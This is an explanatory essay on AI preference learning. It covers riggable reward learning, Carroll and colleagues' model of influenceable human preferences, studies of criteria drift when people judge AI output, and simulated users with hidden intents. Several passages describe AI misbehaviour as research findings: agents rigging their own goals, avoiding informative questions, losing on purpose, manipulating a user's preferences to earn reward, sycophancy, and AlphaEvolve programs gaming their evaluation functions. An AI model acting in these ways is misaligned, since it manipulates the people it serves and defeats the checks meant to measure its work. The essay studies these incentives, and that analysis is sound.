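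A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if there is some rule η, linking environments to reward functions, such that for every history

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h, ξ).

This means the state of the world determines which reward function is right. The agent can learn more about the world by acting, but its actions cannot change which function is right.

A learning process is *unriggable* if the agent cannot shift the result on average. Let e(h) be the average of the reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after history h. The process is unriggable if

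Σ_h P(h | π, ξ) · e(h)

is the same for every policy π, both at the start and from any later point. Otherwise it is riggable. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes are influenceable.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who will become a banker or a doctor and asks one parent which to aim for. Whatever that parent says becomes the child's goal. Banking is easier to succeed at, so a child with the banker's goal scores 10, and one with the doctor's goal scores 1. Everything then depends on what the child expects the parents to say:

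| What the child expects | Goal after asking the mother | Goal after asking the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, on either career with equal probability | Banker or doctor, 50:50 | Banker or doctor, 50:50 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | Banker or doctor, 50:50 | Banker or doctor, 50:50 | Unriggable but influenceable |
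| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

In the last row, the child asks the mother and scores 10. Now suppose that asking her loses the child a point whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1. Asking the father would have been a point better by both the banker's standard and the doctor's, but the child gives up that point to end up with the easier goal.

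The middle row has a problem, although neither parent is a better bet. Suppose the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor. Banking is the right goal if the mother's word is decisive, and medicine is if the father's is. No fact about the world makes both goals right, so the child's choice of parent determines the goal, even though the child can't predict which goal that will be.

Preference reversals put an agent in the situation described in the last row, even when no parents are involved. The student who always chose the P bet but always put a higher price on the $ bet answered both questions sincerely. An agent that scored more by serving people who favour $ bets could ask him for prices. Procedure invariance, meaning that both ways of asking reveal the same preference, would prevent this, just as agreement between the parents does. Where it fails, an agent can determine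 its own goal through the questions it chooses to ask, without lying.

Unriggable processes can go badly wrong too. Suppose a coin decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent should try to win with whichever colour it gets. Before the toss, it can take an action that swaps the goals, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. The chance that its final goal is a win for white is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent swaps the goals and then loses on purpose, which is much easier than winning.

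### Asking pointless questions and avoiding useful ones

Armstrong and colleagues tested the career example on a small grid. The agent started next to the father and two squares from the mother, with money (for a banker) on one side and a stethoscope (for a doctor) on the other. It lost 0.1 points for each move. They treated the mother's answer as correct. They compared an ordinary agent with a "counterfactual" agent, whose goal was whatever the mother would say if the agent asked her.

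| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent does | Score it expects | Score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father and acts on the answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
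| They agree, but the agent does not know on what | Asks the father and acts on the answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the agent can already predict the mother's answer but asks her anyway, because only her actual answer gives it the banker's goal. In the second, it can predict that both parents would say "doctor", so it avoids asking. Until someone answers, it assigns equal probability to each career being right, so it can expect half of 10, which is more than the 1 it could get after an answer of "doctor". An assistant could similarly never ask the manager about a part of the report that would be hard to improve.

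The counterfactual agent has no such reason, because its goal doesn't depend on what it does. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent that must maximise whatever goal someone writes in an envelope an hour from now. That agent can write the goal itself, but it would gain nothing by doing so if it had to maximise the goal the envelope would have contained had the agent never been switched on.

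More generally, the designer chooses a default policy, and the agent serves the goal it would have learned by following that policy. In theory, this makes any learning process uninfluenceable. For the manager, the default might be a month of plain reports in the usual order, and the assistant would serve whatever she would have asked for after that month. If she has a latent preference for seeing the risks first, many defaults would give the same result. If her preference is constructed, the designer's choice of default decides what she "wants", as choosing the mother did in the grid example.

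Armstrong and colleagues note that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Accepting requirements after deployment is such a modification, so the most flexible assistants also have the most opportunity to steer what people ask of them.

### A model in which the person changes

In the career example, the parents' answers are fixed, and the agent only chooses which one to hear. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) consider an agent that can change the person who answers. They point out that alignment methods still generally model a person's preferences as one unchanging reward function. Suppose Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for junk food, but later tells it to forget that and order a burger. A single reward function cannot represent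 her preferences at both times, and the assistant has to follow one of the two instructions.

Their model extends the Markov decision process, the standard description of an agent that acts step by step to collect reward. A Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, has five parts:

- S is the set of possible states of the world, and sₜ is the state at step t.
- Θ is the set of "cognitive states" the person can be in, and θₜ is hers at step t. It covers whatever affects her evaluations, including preferences, beliefs and moods.
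- A is the set of actions open to the system, and aₜ is the one it takes at step t.
- T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ) is the probability of each next state of the world and of the person, given their current states and the system's action.
- R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) is the score that a person in cognitive state θ would give to that step.

The important difference from the assistance game is that the transition function T lets the system's action affect the person's next cognitive state. The reward function R also lets a person use her present frame of mind to evaluate steps she will experience in a different one, as Alice does when she judges her future burgers.

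Carroll and colleagues judge whether a system has influenced someone by comparing it with an inaction policy, under which the system does nothing. A policy influences her if it changes the probabilities of the cognitive states she passes through. An objective creates an influence incentive if the system can score higher by changing her preferences. Their formal definition is a little broader, requiring that every policy that is optimal for the objective influence her, even if only as a side effect.

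### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Their simplest example has one person, two cognitive states and two actions. Bob starts in his natural state and dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, the system can show him some, which puts him in the influenced state for the next step, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. The scores are:

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
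| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

One way to combine these is real-time reward, in which Bob judges each step as he is at that step. Over H steps, the system maximises

Σₜ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), for t = 0 to H − 1.

With three steps, some of the system's options are:

| Plan | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing throughout | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
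| Show conspiracies throughout | −100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Show them once, then stop | −100 | −100 | 10 | −190 |

The system scores highest by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keeping him one. This loses points only at the first step, when Bob still has his natural preferences and objects. Compared with doing nothing, the change scores 110 points less at the first step and 90 more at every later one. Doing nothing would have won by 20 points to 0 over two steps, but the change wins over three or more.

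Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two reward functions in which the person cannot change back. If the system can earn a higher average reward from the changed person than from the original one, real-time reward always creates an influence incentive over a long enough period, because the repeated gain eventually exceeds any one-time loss.

The example uses invented numbers to show that the objective can reward manipulation. It doesn't show that any particular product manipulates people. Adding the scores also assumes that a point means the same to both Bobs, which Carroll and colleagues doubt. If natural Bob could protect himself by changing his −100 to −1,000, influenced Bob could respond by raising his 100, and neither would have a reason to stop.

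Initial reward seems to avoid the problem. It judges every step by the cognitive state Bob started in:

Σₜ R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), for t = 0 to H − 1.

Natural Bob gives three rounds of conspiracies −300 and three rounds of nothing 30, so the system leaves him alone. But if Bob already believes the theories when the system first encounters him, the same calculation gives 300 for conspiracies and −300 for nothing, so the system will keep showing them. If he began to lose interest by himself, it would try to revive that interest, because the calculation doesn't count the preferences he would have after losing it. This effect is called "reward lock-in". Asking him again later may not help, since the system will have kept him in a state in which he says he wants more.

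Optimizing for initial reward can also lead people away from their initial preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has a great ambition to be a poet, even though it would not make him happy. An assistant that serves his initial preferences urges him to become one. He does and hates it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because of an ambition he no longer has.

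An assistant that strictly followed initial reward would ignore the manager's request to "put the risks first" unless she already preferred that order on day one. An assistant that followed real-time reward would comply, but it would also earn more reward by encouraging her to care about things that are easy to provide, such as a page reordered every week, rather than harder ones, such as a prediction of which supplier will be late.

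### Eight ways to choose whose preferences count

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, including these two, and found a flaw in each. The third column gives what a system with each objective would choose for Bob when he starts in his natural state and the system has at least three steps.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Choice for Bob | Flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Influence | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
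| Final reward | The person at the end, judging every step | Influence | Gives almost free rein to influence |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Do nothing | Can lock preferences in, or leave the later person miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have become without the system | Do nothing | Gives up on helping her improve on that course, and can still influence her |
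| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the system may not alter how her preferences evolve | Do nothing | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, ignoring all later steps | Do nothing | Makes systems less capable, and some influence pays off at once |
| Privileged reward | One cognitive state that the designer picks as correct | Depends on the pick | Someone has to decide which state is correct |
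| ParetoUD | Every cognitive state she could reach | Do nothing | Often permits only inaction |

The last objective, one of two that Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, allows influence if no version of the person would object. Write EU_θ(π) for the total score that she would expect policy π to earn if she judged it from cognitive state θ. The policy is acceptable only if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ in Θ.

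Among the acceptable policies, the system picks one that it can't improve for any version of the person without making it worse for another version. In Bob's case, natural Bob rejects any exposure to conspiracies, so doing nothing is the only acceptable policy, even though influenced Bob hates it.

Most of the objectives give sensible results in Bob's case, but their flaws appear in other examples. The initial reward, natural shifts reward and myopic reward objectives would all push Derek into poetry. Myopic reward also favours clickbait, which pleases a reader at first and disillusions her afterwards. A system with a longer horizon would account for that disillusionment and avoid clickbait. Designers therefore can't remove influence incentives just by shortening the planning horizon, although doing so helps in Bob's case.

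Carroll and colleagues also match the objectives to existing methods. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time resemble real-time reward, because users click according to their preferences at that moment. Learning a user's reward function once and then training a system on it resembles initial reward. Training chatbots on human ratings resembles final reward, because annotators judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. Under final reward, a system can score higher by influencing Bob even in a single step, because he gives his verdict after seeing the theories. The matches depend on simplifying assumptions, but the one between chatbot training and final reward is consistent with the sycophancy researchers have found in chatbots.

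### The same numbers for Bob and Diana

Carroll and colleagues give a reason to doubt that a ninth objective could avoid all these flaws. In their example, Diana is tired, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. When tired, she gives 10 to being left alone and −100 to a nudge. When energised, she gives −100 to being left alone and 100 to a nudge. These numbers are the same as Bob's, and the actions move her between the two states in the same way.

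Many people would nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. No rule based only on states, probabilities and scores can do both, because these are identical in the two cases. A system that optimizes real-time reward gets Diana off the sofa and turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, while one that follows ParetoUD leaves them both as they were. Whether the influence is legitimate depends on what the states and scores represent. Even when that is known, people may disagree, since Diana could have good reasons for wanting to be left alone.

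The description may leave out relevant facts. Perhaps Diana signed up for the trainer and Bob never asked for conspiracies. Carroll and colleagues accept that incompleteness is part of the problem, but think it would be very hard to collect everything relevant and express it as scores. Someone would also have to decide what is relevant. Carroll and colleagues show that once a designer has settled on an objective, she can rewrite any DR-MDP as an ordinary problem with one fixed reward function by storing the whole history in the state. The rewritten problem preserves her decision about whose evaluations count, so she has to make that decision first.

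A related difficulty is that "cognitive state" is a broad term. The assistant could change how the manager scores a layout by telling her about the director's reading habits, or by ending every report with the risks until she learns to look for them first. Constrained real-time reward would forbid both as influence, yet most managers would want the information and might resent the conditioning. Carroll and colleagues think beliefs should be modeled separately from preferences, but they expect a complete separation to be very difficult. Inaction is also an awkward baseline for an assistant whose job is to write the reports. Without the assistant, the manager would have read someone else's reports, which would have influenced her too.

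In 2025, Rodemann and colleagues cited the DR-MDP as a step towards handling the feedback between AI systems and the people they learn from. Later projects such as Constructive Alignment and DiscoverLLM involve agents that help users find or form their intent, which makes it harder to treat all influence as a fault. Carroll and colleagues are somewhat encouraged that people manage to help friends who change their minds, even without a theory of which version of the friend to obey. But a friend usually knows whether Diana asked to be pushed. The DR-MDP has no direct way to record that, because its reward functions score what happens to a person and not the change from one set of preferences to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding scores for these changes, so that people could say which changes in themselves they would welcome.

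## Criteria that change while people judge AI output, 2024 to 2026

Bob is invented, but people who check AI output for a living provide some evidence on whether output can change the standards of the person judging it.

A developer who has a language model process thousands of documents can't read every result, so she writes criteria, such as "the summary contains no personal information", and has a program or a second model check each output against them. This only works if she knows her criteria. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues observed that people needed criteria to grade outputs but worked out those criteria by grading, and named the resulting changes "criteria drift".

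### Nine practitioners and a hundred tweets

Shankar and colleagues built EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, asks the user to mark some outputs good or bad, and picks the automatic checks that agree best with those marks. Nine people who had built products with language models tried it for up to 40 minutes while thinking aloud. They worked with outputs from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. The model had picked out up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets and described each entity in a sentence.

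Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they came across a new kind of bad output, but EvalGen didn't let them do so until they started another round. The same five also reinterpreted existing criteria to suit the model's outputs. For example, two participants required the entities to be proper nouns and at first failed any output that contained an exception. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns.

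The two participants may have loosened the rule for several reasons. They may never have meant "all" strictly, and noticed this only when the rule rejected an output they found acceptable. They may have concluded that this model couldn't do better and that a strict rule was therefore useless, while still preferring outputs without exceptions. Or they may have got used to exceptions, in which case they would have kept the strict rule if the first twenty outputs had been flawless. Only the last is a constructed preference, and the study can't show which reason applied.

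Another participant noticed that some outputs kept the hashtag from a tweet, while others turned "#Nike" into "Nike". The instructions told the model not to extract hashtags, which didn't settle whether "Nike" was acceptable. One person wanted the company left out altogether, and another wanted it included without the symbol. The participant who noticed the problem said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." This looks more like a gap in the instructions than a change of mind, since the participants had probably never considered the case.

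The students in the gambling experiments had felt sure of their choices, but these practitioners often did not, and said things like "I guess" as they graded. When Shankar and colleagues asked them whether the final checks matched their grades, the answers ranged from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, mainly because people were still unsure of their own criteria. One participant mentioned twice that they had marked an output bad only to stay consistent with earlier grades, so their standard would have looked steady to anyone who saw only the grades.

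Some of the criteria also came from the tool. Seven of the nine participants had EvalGen suggest criteria before they graded anything, and eight were pleasantly surprised by how well its suggestions reflected what they wanted. They may have recognised their own standards in the list, or they may have adopted the standards of GPT-4, which wrote it. Their sense that the criteria were their own doesn't show which happened, because many annotators in Wu's choice blindness experiment defended answers they had rejected.

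### Would the criteria settle with more time?

Shankar and colleagues doubt that people would settle on their criteria even if given an hour or two instead of forty minutes, because the participants were adapting their criteria to the behaviour of one model. A new model or an edited prompt would produce different mistakes, and people would change their criteria again. Shankar and colleagues compare this to teachers who revise a grading scheme as they discover which errors their students make, and to courts, where new cases keep arriving and standards are never fully settled.

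They conclude that nobody can fully determine criteria before judging outputs. That may be true of written criteria without being true of preferences. A developer may never have imagined that a model would invent a company, but she will object when it does, and she would have objected on the first day if asked. Her list of criteria could therefore grow for years without any change in her preferences.

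Changing "all" to "most" is better evidence of a changed standard, because the same output then gets a different verdict. Some participants also changed earlier grades, though they may have been correcting mistakes.

Designers of newer tools assume that criteria will drift and plan for it. For example, *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, a tool for building scoring rules, and cites drift as a reason to derive the rules from outputs instead of asking people for them in advance. This approach makes sense whether the criteria are latent or constructed, since either kind may appear only once people have outputs to react to.

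### Criteria written before and after seeing the answers

Shankar and colleagues let participants decide when to write their criteria. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) collected criteria from every participant before and after they saw output. The participants were five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, and ten lay users who had previously received nutrition advice or help with their studies. Five language models did the same task.

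Each participant worked through three requests in one field, such as a question from a woman with Crohn's disease about what to eat, or a request for help from a student stuck halfway through an equation. They spent about ten minutes writing criteria from the request alone, then about fifteen minutes reading three AI answers and refining or adding criteria.

The experts' first lists drew on their training. Dietitians set limits on added sugar, and teachers specified which of the student's mistakes an answer should identify. Lay users wanted plain language and a clear layout from the start, while the models mostly restated the request. After reading the answers, people wrote about as many criteria as before, but on different topics. These are some of the larger shifts, in average criteria per person:

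| Group and topic | From the request alone | Refined or added after reading answers |
|---|---|---|
| Dietitians, understandable wording | 0 | 4.2 |
| Dietitians, visual formatting | 0 | 1.4 |
| Dietitians, follow-up questions to the user | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Teachers, visual formatting | 0 | 1.8 |
| Lay users in nutrition, dietary information | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| Lay users in mathematics, providing examples | 2.0 | 0.2 |

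The decreases are harder to interpret than the increases because the last column counts only criteria that people changed or added. A dietitian who had already asked for follow-up questions and was happy with her wording would not appear there. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that the answers may have narrowed people's attention and made some topics seem less relevant. That is possible, but the counts don't show that anyone abandoned a criterion.

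Experts and lay users often added criteria because an answer contained an error or left something out, but they also added some because they liked something they saw. One answer began by saying that a breakfast cereal was a poor choice for the user, and a dietitian then wrote, "Should include if it is an ideal choice right away". The dietitian had read the same question ten minutes earlier without asking for the verdict to come first. This new criterion is very close to the manager's request.

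The three groups' criteria also became more alike. After reading the answers, experts and models added criteria for headings, lists and a clear structure, which lay users already had, and experts added criteria for encouragement. One model added a criterion that answers state the cereal's sugar content only after it had read an answer that did so, whereas a dietitian had included this from the start. Some criteria still conflicted. One model's criteria called for an explanation of the glycemic index, while a dietitian wanted to leave the term out.

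### Drift or overfitting?

Szymanski and colleagues ask how much of the change in people's criteria is real criteria drift and how much is a reaction to the particular answers they saw. They compare such a reaction to overfitting in machine learning, where a model fits its training data so closely that it does badly on new data.

After seeing an answer that recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling for weight loss, one dietitian added a criterion ruling them out. Dietitians had already listed diets to avoid before they saw any answers, so the general objection to unsuitable diets existed beforehand. The answers determined which diets were named, and if one had recommended a juice fast, she would probably have banned that instead. Her criterion reflects a latent preference, but it is too narrow for checking the next thousand answers.

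A constructed preference can also apply to new output. The dietitian who wanted the verdict first may have acquired that preference from a single answer and now want it in every answer she reads. Testing criteria on new answers would therefore identify the overfitted ones, but it would not show which preferences people had at the start.

The convergence between groups is also ambiguous. Everyone read the same three answers, which may have pushed them all the same way. Szymanski and colleagues favour this explanation and cite research on how people update their beliefs when they receive the same evidence. But most people probably like clear headings already and don't think to ask for them until they see an answer with headings next to one without. The study also had no group that spent the extra fifteen minutes rereading the request, so some of the additions could be second thoughts unrelated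 to the answers.

Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write their criteria before seeing any output, so that the answers don't influence their professional standards. Shankar's participants leaned toward looking at outputs first. The two who graded some before choosing criteria were glad they had, and one who hadn't said the tool should make everyone look at twenty examples first. The dietitians' results give some support to both approaches. Their limits on sugar did not depend on seeing an answer, but their criteria about wording apparently did, and an expert who wrote criteria only beforehand would have left those out.

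Developers who train models against written criteria may also revise those criteria as a model learns to satisfy them. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of such methods, treats it as an open theoretical question when a revision improves the evaluation and when it merely overfits to the current model. Revisions also make progress harder to measure, because a higher score may reflect a different standard.

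### How much judgments vary anyway

People don't always give the same answer twice, even when nothing has changed their standards. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) measured this with 63 researchers at Duke University, who rated seven research ideas in each of two rounds, usually a few weeks apart. Six ideas in each round came from an AI system. The seventh came from a published paper and was the same both times, though the researchers didn't know it would be repeated.

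On average, the repeated idea scored 0.44 points higher out of 10 in the second round, which could be chance (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01). Individual scores moved much more. The reliability coefficient, which would be 1 if everyone had repeated their score exactly, was 0.59. The typical error in a single rating was 1.585 points, so one person's score would have to change by more than

1.96 × √2 × 1.585 ≈ 4.4 points

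before we could confidently call it a real change of opinion.

Despite the paper's title, stable standards and unreliable ratings explain these results at least as well as drift does. The researchers rating the ideas didn't significantly change the weight they gave to originality, clarity or any of the other six qualities in the second round. The quality of the ideas they had read just before the repeated idea didn't significantly affect the repeated idea's score either. But Zhang and colleagues had chosen the eight qualities themselves, so the raters couldn't add new criteria, which made up much of the drift in the other two studies.

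Ordinary variation of this size makes individual cases hard to interpret. A practitioner who rejects a tweet summary and accepts it ten minutes later may have a new standard, or may have been undecided both times. Such variation can also mislead developers. Zhang and colleagues used the first round of ratings to tune how their AI system selected ideas, and the ideas it selected for the second round scored 0.29 points higher. But the unchanged idea had gained 0.44 points over the same period, and the apparent improvement disappeared once they corrected for that increase.

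### Changed goals and better instructions

The longest of these studies involved mathematicians using AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for solutions by evolving computer programs. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program, and an evaluation function that scores any program the system produces. Language models then rewrite the program thousands of times and build on the versions that score well.

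In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues followed 11 mathematicians who created more than 2,300 experiments over three months, or roughly 200 each. Participants typically ran short experiments, looked at the results, and revised the setup before starting a longer run. One deliberately spent little time working out what to ask for, expecting it to be easier to see the system's guess and correct it. Bäuerle and colleagues call this process of discovering and refining a goal through use "intentmaking".

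Some revised experiments kept their original goal. One mathematician was using AlphaEvolve to look for a small number of hyperplanes, flat slices through a many-dimensional shape, that together cut all of the shape's edges. The system made little progress because its score didn't show whether it was getting closer, so the mathematician and a member of the AlphaEvolve team discussed giving partial credit for cutting most of the edges. The mathematician still wanted to cut all of them. In another experiment, a program raised its score by creating a new kind of list and redefining what "length" meant. Closing that loophole changed the instructions but not the goal.

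Bäuerle and colleagues make a similar distinction between learning about the mathematical problem and learning how the system behaves. The distinction is useful, but neither kind of learning has to change what someone wants. A more direct test is whether the mathematician would have accepted, on the first day, a result that satisfies the old evaluation function but fails the new one. Nobody would have accepted the fake list, so ruling it out didn't change the goal. If the mathematician would have accepted the old result then but rejects it now, the goal has changed.

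Two papers from the study show how this works in practice. Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic*, describes about eleven experiments on a procedure that removes the sharp points and crossings from a geometric shape step by step. Bérczi wanted a ranking function, a measure of complexity that keeps falling as the procedure runs, to prove that the procedure eventually stops. In the first few runs, the system exploited a by-product of the procedure that revealed how many steps had passed. Most of the work was adjusting the test cases and the scoring until they matched the intended goal.

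But Bérczi also refined what would count as a solution. In this branch of geometry, the usual measures can stay level for a long time or even rise. A "delayed" ranking function only has to fall within a limited number of steps, and Bérczi adjusted its definition to allow for long level stretches, so a function that failed the earlier definition could now qualify. Bérczi still wanted the function in order to prove that the procedure stops. The goal therefore changed only if we describe it as finding a particular kind of function, rather than as proving that the procedure stops. Similarly, the manager's request could be new even though she already disliked surprises.

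In the other paper, *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (2026), Ellenberg, Libedinsky and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to search for pairs of permutations that maximize a particular quantity. Its programs revealed a pattern that the mathematicians had not expected, and they proved that the pattern continues for arbitrarily large cases. They learned a great deal from the search, but apparently did not change what they were looking for.

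Bäuerle and colleagues logged the configuration of all 2,300 experiments, including each one's evaluation function. These configurations show what people told the system to do, so we can't tell from them how often anyone's goal changed.

### Randomising what people see first

None of these studies randomly assigned people to see different outputs first and compared the criteria they then wrote. Shankar's participants chose whether to grade before choosing criteria. Szymanski and colleagues randomised the order of the three answers but report no results by order, and the mathematicians picked their own problems. *First Impressions* (2026) comes close in a different setting. Each participant saw either an AI summary or customer reviews first for every product, but the experiment measured opinions of the products, not the criteria behind those opinions.

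The missing experiment would be simple to run. Researchers could recruit managers who have never used a reporting assistant and randomly divide them into two groups. Group A would read weekly reports that end with the risks, and group B would read reports that end with the budget and have the risks in the middle. Every manager would then list her requirements. The numbers below are all invented.

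Say that 80% of group A and 35% of group B ask for the risks first. The reports clearly made a difference, but to how many people? Each manager belongs to one of four types, depending on whether she would ask after reading the A reports, the B reports, both or neither. Let *a* and *b* be the shares who ask in groups A and B, and let *x* be the unknown share of all managers who would ask in either case. Then *a* − *x* would ask only after the A reports, and *b* − *x* only after the B reports. The share who would answer differently depending on their group is

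D = (*a* − *x*) + (*b* − *x*) = *a* + *b* − 2*x*.

The experiment doesn't reveal *x*, because each manager reads only one set of reports before she answers. But *x* can't be larger than *a* or *b*. It can't be negative, and it can't be so small that the managers who would ask in at least one case, *a* + *b* − *x*, come to more than 100%. Putting the largest and smallest possible values of *x* into the formula gives

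|*a* − *b*| ≤ D ≤ the smaller of *a* + *b* and 2 − *a* − *b*.

With 80% and 35%, *x* lies between 15% and 35%, so D lies between 45% and 85%. If both groups had come out at 70%, *x* would lie between 40% and 70%, and D between 0 and 60%. The table shows the mix of managers at each extreme:

| Share asking in groups A and B | Would ask in either case | Only after A | Only after B | In neither case | Would answer differently |
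|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 35%, lowest | 35% | 45% | 0% | 20% | 45% |
| 80% and 35%, highest | 15% | 65% | 20% | 0% | 85% |
| 70% and 70%, lowest | 70% | 0% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| 70% and 70%, highest | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0% | 60% |

The last two rows show that two groups can ask for a feature equally often even when the reports determined the answers of more than half the managers, as long as the reports swayed equal numbers in each direction. A researcher who saw 70% in both groups could therefore be badly wrong to conclude that the preference was latent.

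Statisticians call these limits Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds and use them to assess how many people a treatment harms. According to *Individual Treatment Effect* (2025), the two percentages alone can't give a narrower range for yes-or-no outcomes. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) notes that random assignment doesn't narrow the range either, because it doesn't show how the same person would respond in both groups. The range also assumes that the percentages are exact. With 100 managers in each group, the 45-point gap would have a margin of error of about 12 points.

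Knowing more about the managers beforehand can narrow the range. *What's the Harm?* (2022) applies the bounds separately to people with different characteristics and then combines the results. Suppose half the managers run construction projects and half run software projects. Among the construction managers, 90% ask after the A reports and 50% after the B reports, while among the software managers, 50% ask after A and 90% after B. Both groups of reports still come out at 70% overall, which is consistent with no manager answering differently. But within each profession, between 40% and 60% of managers would answer differently, so the same range applies to all the managers together.

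Some managers would also answer differently for no particular reason. If every manager had a 70% chance of asking for the risks first, whatever she read, two answers from the same person would disagree 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time, even though the reports had no effect. To estimate how often this happens, the researchers could ask some managers twice after the same set of reports, as Zhang and colleagues did with their repeated idea. The gap between 80% and 35% is safer evidence of influence, because random answers don't favour one group.

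### A second session with all the reports

A gap between the groups still wouldn't show that the reports created a preference. Managers who read the A reports may have learned something that the others didn't, such as how easily they can miss a warning on the last page. The researchers could check this by bringing everyone back, giving each group the other group's reports, and asking for requirements again.

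Suppose the gap remains, with 78% of group A and 45% of group B now asking for the risks first. Then at least 33% of managers would have ended up with a different requirement if they had started with the other reports. Since everyone would have read the same reports by then, this would be strong evidence that the first ones they read helped create their preferences.

That result would not show how the gap arose. Managers might be sticking to a requirement because they had already stated it, in which case the first questionnaire caused part of the gap. To separate the effect of stating requirements from the effect of reading the reports, half of each group could read the first set of reports without listing any requirements. If the gap were just as large among those managers, the reports alone would be enough to explain it.

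If both groups instead end up at 75%, the order no longer matters on average, and the first gap probably came from what each group had not yet seen. But by the same calculation as before, up to 50% of managers could still have reached a different answer in the other order. Even if none would have, reading both sets might have given everyone a preference that nobody had on the first day. This is one explanation for the convergence that Szymanski and colleagues found.

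A third group of managers who listed requirements without reading any reports would help a little. If few of them asked for the risks to come first, that would show that few managers ask for this unprompted. It would not show how many already had the preference but didn't think to mention it, and asking them directly might create it.

The results would also depend on which reports the researchers chose. If the two sets were nearly identical, a small gap would mean very little.

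## AI agents that help users find or form their intent, 2025 to 2026

Training or testing an AI assistant takes many conversations, so developers often have a second language model play the user. Whoever designs this simulated user has to decide what preferences it has and when they form, without waiting for an experiment on where requirements come from. According to *AcCoRD* (2026), which presents a new benchmark, existing benchmarks for agents fully specify the user's preferences at the start.

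*Beyond expert users* (2026) points out that if a simulated user can answer any question about her preferences, an agent does best by asking her many questions before it does anything else. But a manager who had never thought about report layouts would not have the answers. The paper instead simulates a shopper who starts with preferences about only some of a product's features and forms others during the conversation.

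### A simulated user with a hidden tree

In *DISCOVERLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained assistants for users who cannot yet say what they want. In their example, a user asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson. The first draft seems wrong to her, so she asks for "a unique tone", but when the assistant asks which tone, she doesn't know. The next draft is too emotional and the one after that too distant. She realises only after several more turns that she wants an essay that is personally revealing but emotionally restrained.

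Their simulated user has a hidden hierarchy of requirements, which they call intents. They build it in four steps:

1. A language model reads a finished work, such as a short story from Reddit, and lists the specific requirements it meets.
2. The model makes each requirement more general in stages, for example from "tabby cat" to "cat" to "pet".
3. It arranges the results in trees, with general requirements at the top and specific ones below. An average work yields five or six trees with about 27 intents in total.
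4. The simulated user starts with some of the top-level intents and makes a vague request, such as a poem with an animal in it.

Let Iₜ be the set of intents that the user has discovered by turn t, and let R(Iₜ) be the undiscovered intents directly below them. For a reply rₜ and an intent v, φ(rₜ, v) is 1 if the reply asks about v or contains something that satisfies it, and 0 otherwise. The set then grows by the rule

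Iₜ₊₁ = Iₜ ∪ {v ∈ R(Iₜ) : φ(rₜ, v) = 1}.

The user can state only the intents she has discovered. If she has discovered "pet" but not "cat", she can't give a useful answer to "what type of pet?", but a draft with a cat in it leads her to ask for a cat.

Related alternatives in a reply also count towards discovering an intent. If the intent is "cat", each alternative, such as a dog or a rabbit, adds 0.25 to a running score. When the score passes a random threshold between 0 and 1, the intent moves from undiscovered to emerging, and the user can hint at it. If the score passes the threshold again, the intent becomes discovered. With a threshold of 0.6, a reply offering a dog and a rabbit would bring the score to only 0.5, but a hamster in the next reply would raise it to 0.75.

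Each reply earns one point for every newly discovered intent and loses up to one point for length:

reward = (|Iₜ₊₁| − |Iₜ|) − min(0.001 · max(0, tokens − 250), 1).

Tokens are the pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. A reply of 750 tokens that brings out two intents scores 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. (In one later stage of training, the penalty began at 500 tokens.)

### Results in simulation and with 75 people

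Kim and colleagues trained two small open models on creative writing, technical writing and drawing. These are their results for one of the models, Qwen3-8B, in creative writing:

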